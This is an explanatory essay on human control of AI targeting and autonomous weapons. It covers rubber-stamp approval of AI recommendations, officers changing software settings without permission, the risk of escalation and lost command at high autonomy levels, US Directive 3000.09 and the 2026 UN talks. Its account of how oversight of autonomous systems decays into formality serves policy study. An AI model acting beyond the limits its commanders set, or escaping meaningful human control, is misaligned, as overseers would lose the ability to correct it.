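Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, named an essay after a scene in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt and, when the belt speeds up, hide the ones they miss in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras expect officers who approve AI recommendations in intense combat to fail in much the same way, in three steps:

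1. Demand rises. More sensors, large numbers of autonomous systems and networked operations produce decisions that are both faster and more complex.
2. A bottleneck forms. Officers can't slow the clock, so they decide badly, late or not at all. Each delay also makes the decisions after it more out of date.
3. People improvise. They approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the software, or change its settings without permission, for example so that it handles more cases by itself.

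Improvising shortens the queue, so the headquarters appears to be coping and the problem stays hidden. Hill and Gerras point out that an officer who approves decisions in bundles is in effect on the loop, even if the headquarters still says the officer is in the loop. Unauthorised settings can also disrupt other units that depend on the same system.

Hill and Gerras conclude that lethal AI systems that act without human intervention are "probably inevitable". Their essay is mainly a diagnosis, but one remedy follows from it. People could decide earlier, while they have time to judge, what a system may attack, where, for how long and at what risk to civilians. Meaningful human command, in which a commander delegates a whole mission within limits, is one version of this approach.

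They add that an AI system designed to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than an officer who uses AI. They cite research in which people judged job applicants as less human when an algorithm had selected them. But hiring is very different from targeting, and Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiments were more reluctant to approve a strike when the information came from AI.

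The argument is weakest where it claims that officers can't slow the pace of decisions. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli officer who said of Lavender that "the targets never end". But the short reviews in Gaza seem to have been a choice, so Lavender is evidence that bottlenecks and rubber-stamping happen, but it doesn't show that they were unavoidable.

### Racing an enemy that doesn't wait for approval

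An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that human review can be both a safeguard and a handicap. AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the decision cycle still runs at human speed if a person has to decide. An enemy willing to let its machines decide would run at machine speed. The article applies this argument only to decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence determines the outcome.

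Its best evidence comes from cybersecurity. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. The average fell to a year around 2021 and a month in 2025. In 2026 it fell to a week, then a day. The tracker projects that it will fall to one minute by 2028. A defender who waits hours for someone to review each repair could lose the network before the review begins.

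Physical combat is different because the action itself takes time. Suppose software takes 10 seconds to produce a recommendation and an officer takes four minutes to review it:

| | Strike on a launcher | Blocking a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Human review | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Action | 6 minutes of flight | 1 second |
| Total with review | 10 min 10 s | 4 min 11 s |
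| Total without review | 6 min 10 s | 11 s |
| Gain from dropping review | 1.6 times as fast | 23 times as fast |

The smaller gain can still matter. If the launcher drives off after ten minutes, the reviewed strike arrives ten seconds too late. But The Cipher Brief's claim that "orders of magnitude" separate the two speeds fits cyberattacks much better than air strikes.

Faster decisions also help less when weapons are scarce. Suppose one army attacks 100 targets an hour without review and gets 10 percent wrong. Its opponent reviews each target, attacks 60 an hour and gets 3 percent wrong. After an hour, the faster army has hit 90 real targets and the slower one about 58. But if each has only 100 missiles, the faster army hits 90 real targets in total and the slower one hits 97, although it takes 40 minutes longer.

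It is also uncertain how many enemies would give up human approval. The Cipher Brief says only that they "may not accept the same ceiling". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflict zones but have not been widely deployed. Each side may still remove its own safeguards because it expects the other to do so first.

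Winning individual engagements faster doesn't necessarily win a war. In an essay published by CSIS, James Johnson, a strategic studies lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, defends John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop against critics who say it explains air combat well but is of little use for insurgencies or nuclear crises. Johnson thinks people misread the loop as a theory about speed, when its most important part is orientation, or making sense of the situation. A force that misunderstands its enemy can complete the loop quickly and still do the wrong thing. The war with Iran, which continued for months after a very fast opening attack, fits his view, but one war can't settle the question, because the United States might have done worse with a slower campaign.

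### Why war's novelty calls for human judgment

Johnson argues that AI makes human judgment more important. AI learns patterns from past data, but an enemy changes tactics in response and tries to do things nobody has seen before. Nuclear war is the extreme case because there is almost no real data on how leaders behave in one, so developers would have to train a system on simulations that may rest on wrong assumptions.

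Commanders also face questions that better data and predictions can't answer, such as when to seek peace or which interests are worth soldiers' lives. Because a small tactical decision can have strategic effects, Johnson thinks even junior leaders will need to judge when to rely on AI and when to override it.

Part of this argument is out of date. Johnson's examples include AI systems that play the video game *StarCraft II* and fly simulated dogfights, and current models can reason about unfamiliar problems in ways those systems could not. But models still make mistakes when conditions differ from their training. For example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany, according to a 2026 policy paper by ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group). The model may also be wrong without indicating any uncertainty.

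New situations are a serious problem for anyone who wants to settle decisions in advance, because rules cover the situations their writers imagined. However, this doesn't mean a person should approve every shot, because people also struggle with new situations, especially under stress. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter. Johnson's argument is most convincing for decisions about aims, escalation and unusual cases, where people have time to think.

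### When approval is only a formality

An approval can also be a mere formality. The Cipher Brief asks what the person in the loop actually does. Officers who redo the software's analysis lose most of the time it saved, but without redoing it they can't confirm that it was right. Requiring an approval that nobody can perform properly may be the worst arrangement, because it slows the system down without making it much safer.

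The article compares this with Microsoft's "digital escorts", which ProPublica reported on in 2025. Engineers in China maintained cloud systems for the US government. To satisfy security rules, less skilled Americans entered the changes for them, often without understanding what they were entering. An officer who approves strikes in this way would be the obvious person to blame for a mistake, even though developers, testers and senior commanders had settled most of the decision beforehand.

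But an officer can also check part of the analysis without redoing all of it. For example, the officer can ask for a current picture of one building without repeating a search through thousands of images. The display experiments suggested that people catch more errors when they have a specific claim to check against independent information. A quick check can therefore be useful, but it can reveal only some kinds of error.

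Philosophers and lawyers have tried to define what separates real control from a formality. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) review work on "meaningful human control", a term that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. No definition is universally accepted, but such control generally requires that people understand the system, have enough time and power to change the outcome, and can be held responsible for it.

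One account, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, requires that the process leading to an action respond to the reasons for and against it. If officers approve recommendations with planted errors as often as sound ones, their approval doesn't respond to those reasons.

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to time-critical defences. This would at least prevent fully autonomous attacks from becoming the default. But officers who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target described themselves as a rubber stamp, so five seconds is far too little time to judge an ambiguous target. The legal minimum could also become the usual time.

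### Which decisions are really too fast?

A simple test is to ask what would happen if the officer waited an hour:

| Decision | Effect of waiting an hour | Where human judgment fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept a ballistic missile | The missile has landed | Limits set beforehand, with a person able to stop the system |
| Isolate a hacked computer | The attack may have spread | Automatic action, then a prompt review |
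| Strike a launcher about to move | The launcher has probably gone | A short review, or no strike if civilians may be nearby |
| Strike a fixed military base | Usually very little | Approval of each target, with current data |

The last column is a judgment, not an experimental finding. It depends on how much time is available and whether someone can reverse the action. A computer blocked by mistake is easy to reconnect, so an automatic block made in error may be acceptable when a mistaken automatic strike is not.

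Even in missile defence, people have time to consider some decisions. In a saturation attack, a Patriot crew may not have time to approve each shot, but commanders can decide hours earlier whether to allow automatic mode. They also have time to turn it off when friendly aircraft are due to return.

Planned strikes can be urgent for good military reasons. An attacker may want to hit many bases at once, before the enemy moves its aircraft or hides its equipment. But this urgency mainly limits when the attacker can launch its missiles, not when staff can check the targets. Staff could have checked the base in Minab weeks before the war, so the speed of the fighting does not explain its outdated record.

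### Does earlier judgment solve the problem?

Two researchers at the US National Defense University have described how a person's authority moves as a system becomes more autonomous. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, divide the change into five levels, simplified here:

| Level | What the system does | Where human authority lies | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Finds patterns and makes recommendations | A person decides directly | Overconfidence in the output |
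| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | A person decides, relying on AI | People consider too few options |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | A person watches and can intervene | Passive monitoring |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within set missions | People design and authorise the system | Nobody is clearly responsible |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs its own actions | Leaders set policy, away from the action | Escalation and loss of command |

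By this scheme, Maven is mostly at level 2 and a Patriot battery in automatic mode is around level 3 or 4. Annett and Giordano argue that people still exercise judgment at the higher levels, but through design and policy. They think the danger comes more from people becoming less engaged than from autonomy itself.

One proposed model would require human checkpoints when a situation reaches a set level of escalation, along with understandable outputs and records that others can audit. It would give people more involvement when risks are high and AI more autonomy when time is short. These two principles conflict in the hardest decisions, which are both risky and urgent. The model is useful for seeing where authority lies, but it has no experimental support yet.

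Making judgments earlier, during design and testing, solves part of the cognitive problem. Designers and testers can take months, consult specialists and repeat a trial, while an officer may have only seconds. With a single correction, they can also fix a mistake for every unit that uses the system.

People who set criteria in advance have to imagine situations that an officer on duty would see. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as darkness or a missing radio reply, can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty can combine in more than a million. The criteria that classified the British Tornado as a missile were set in advance and were too broad. A mistake in the criteria also affects every battery that uses them, whereas separate officers may make different mistakes.

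Rare errors are also hard to test for. In Iraq, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. To be 95 percent confident that a new system's rate was lower, testers would need about 61,000 simulated friendly flights without a mistaken shot. Computers can simulate that many, but the result assumes that the simulation resembles the next war. Testers might also have to repeat the whole test after a major software update.

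Earlier judgment works best when the facts are unlikely to change before the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to normal use. A rule that treated the bus as a target could be right when a commander set it but wrong by the time of the strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would leave designers less to foresee, though it would not remove every error.

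### What US rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 already relies heavily on judgment before combat. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 version, like the one before it, doesn't explain what "appropriate" means. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2023, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force", but a person can be responsible without approving each shot.

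The directive does set more specific requirements:

- Operators must have training and an interface that makes clear which actions they perform and which the system performs.
- A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or ask an operator.
- Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them.
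- Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against urgent or saturation attacks don't need this senior approval, provided that an operator can intervene and they target objects rather than people.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the separate rule on human judgment still applies.

The directive also distinguishes choosing specific targets from choosing a type of target. An officer who selects a particular formation of tanks can send a semi-autonomous weapon to attack it. If the officer tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon has to select the targets itself, so it counts as autonomous. Setting limits in advance therefore does not count as selecting a target under US policy.

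The directive doesn't cover decision support such as Maven, although it covers the same kind of software inside a weapon system. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020 and quoted in the directive, apply more widely. Under them, staff should use "appropriate levels of judgment and care". But neither document specifies how much time or evidence an officer needs before approving a recommendation.

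President Trump's June 2026 order to revise the directive could change this, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. Around the time of the order, he also told the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a recent memo sets deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command could increase the use of autonomous weapons without changing the rule on human judgment.

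### What countries agreed at the UN

On 21 November 2026, countries at a UN weapons conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but didn't commit to making it binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

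The talks build on a report that a UN expert group adopted in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it didn't reflect all the group's progress. A July draft had required human judgment and control, with specific measures to put this into practice. In October, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, reported that the text had lost wording on human control and protection, so the July draft doesn't reliably show what an agreement would require.

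The expert group's definition could also cover some decision-support systems. It includes a combination of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and killing someone without an operator's intervention. The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that a literal reading might include parts of a network that could merely contribute to such an attack. On that reading, a platform like Maven might count if it could pass targets to a weapon that attacks them on its own. Sari doubts that the definition settles how closely the parts must be connected.

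*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), an earlier draft, stated that a weapon could still count as autonomous even if a person had set the parameters for its targets. If negotiators returned to that wording, a country couldn't avoid the rules just by moving human judgment to an earlier stage. But decisions under the convention require consensus, so any member can block an agreement.
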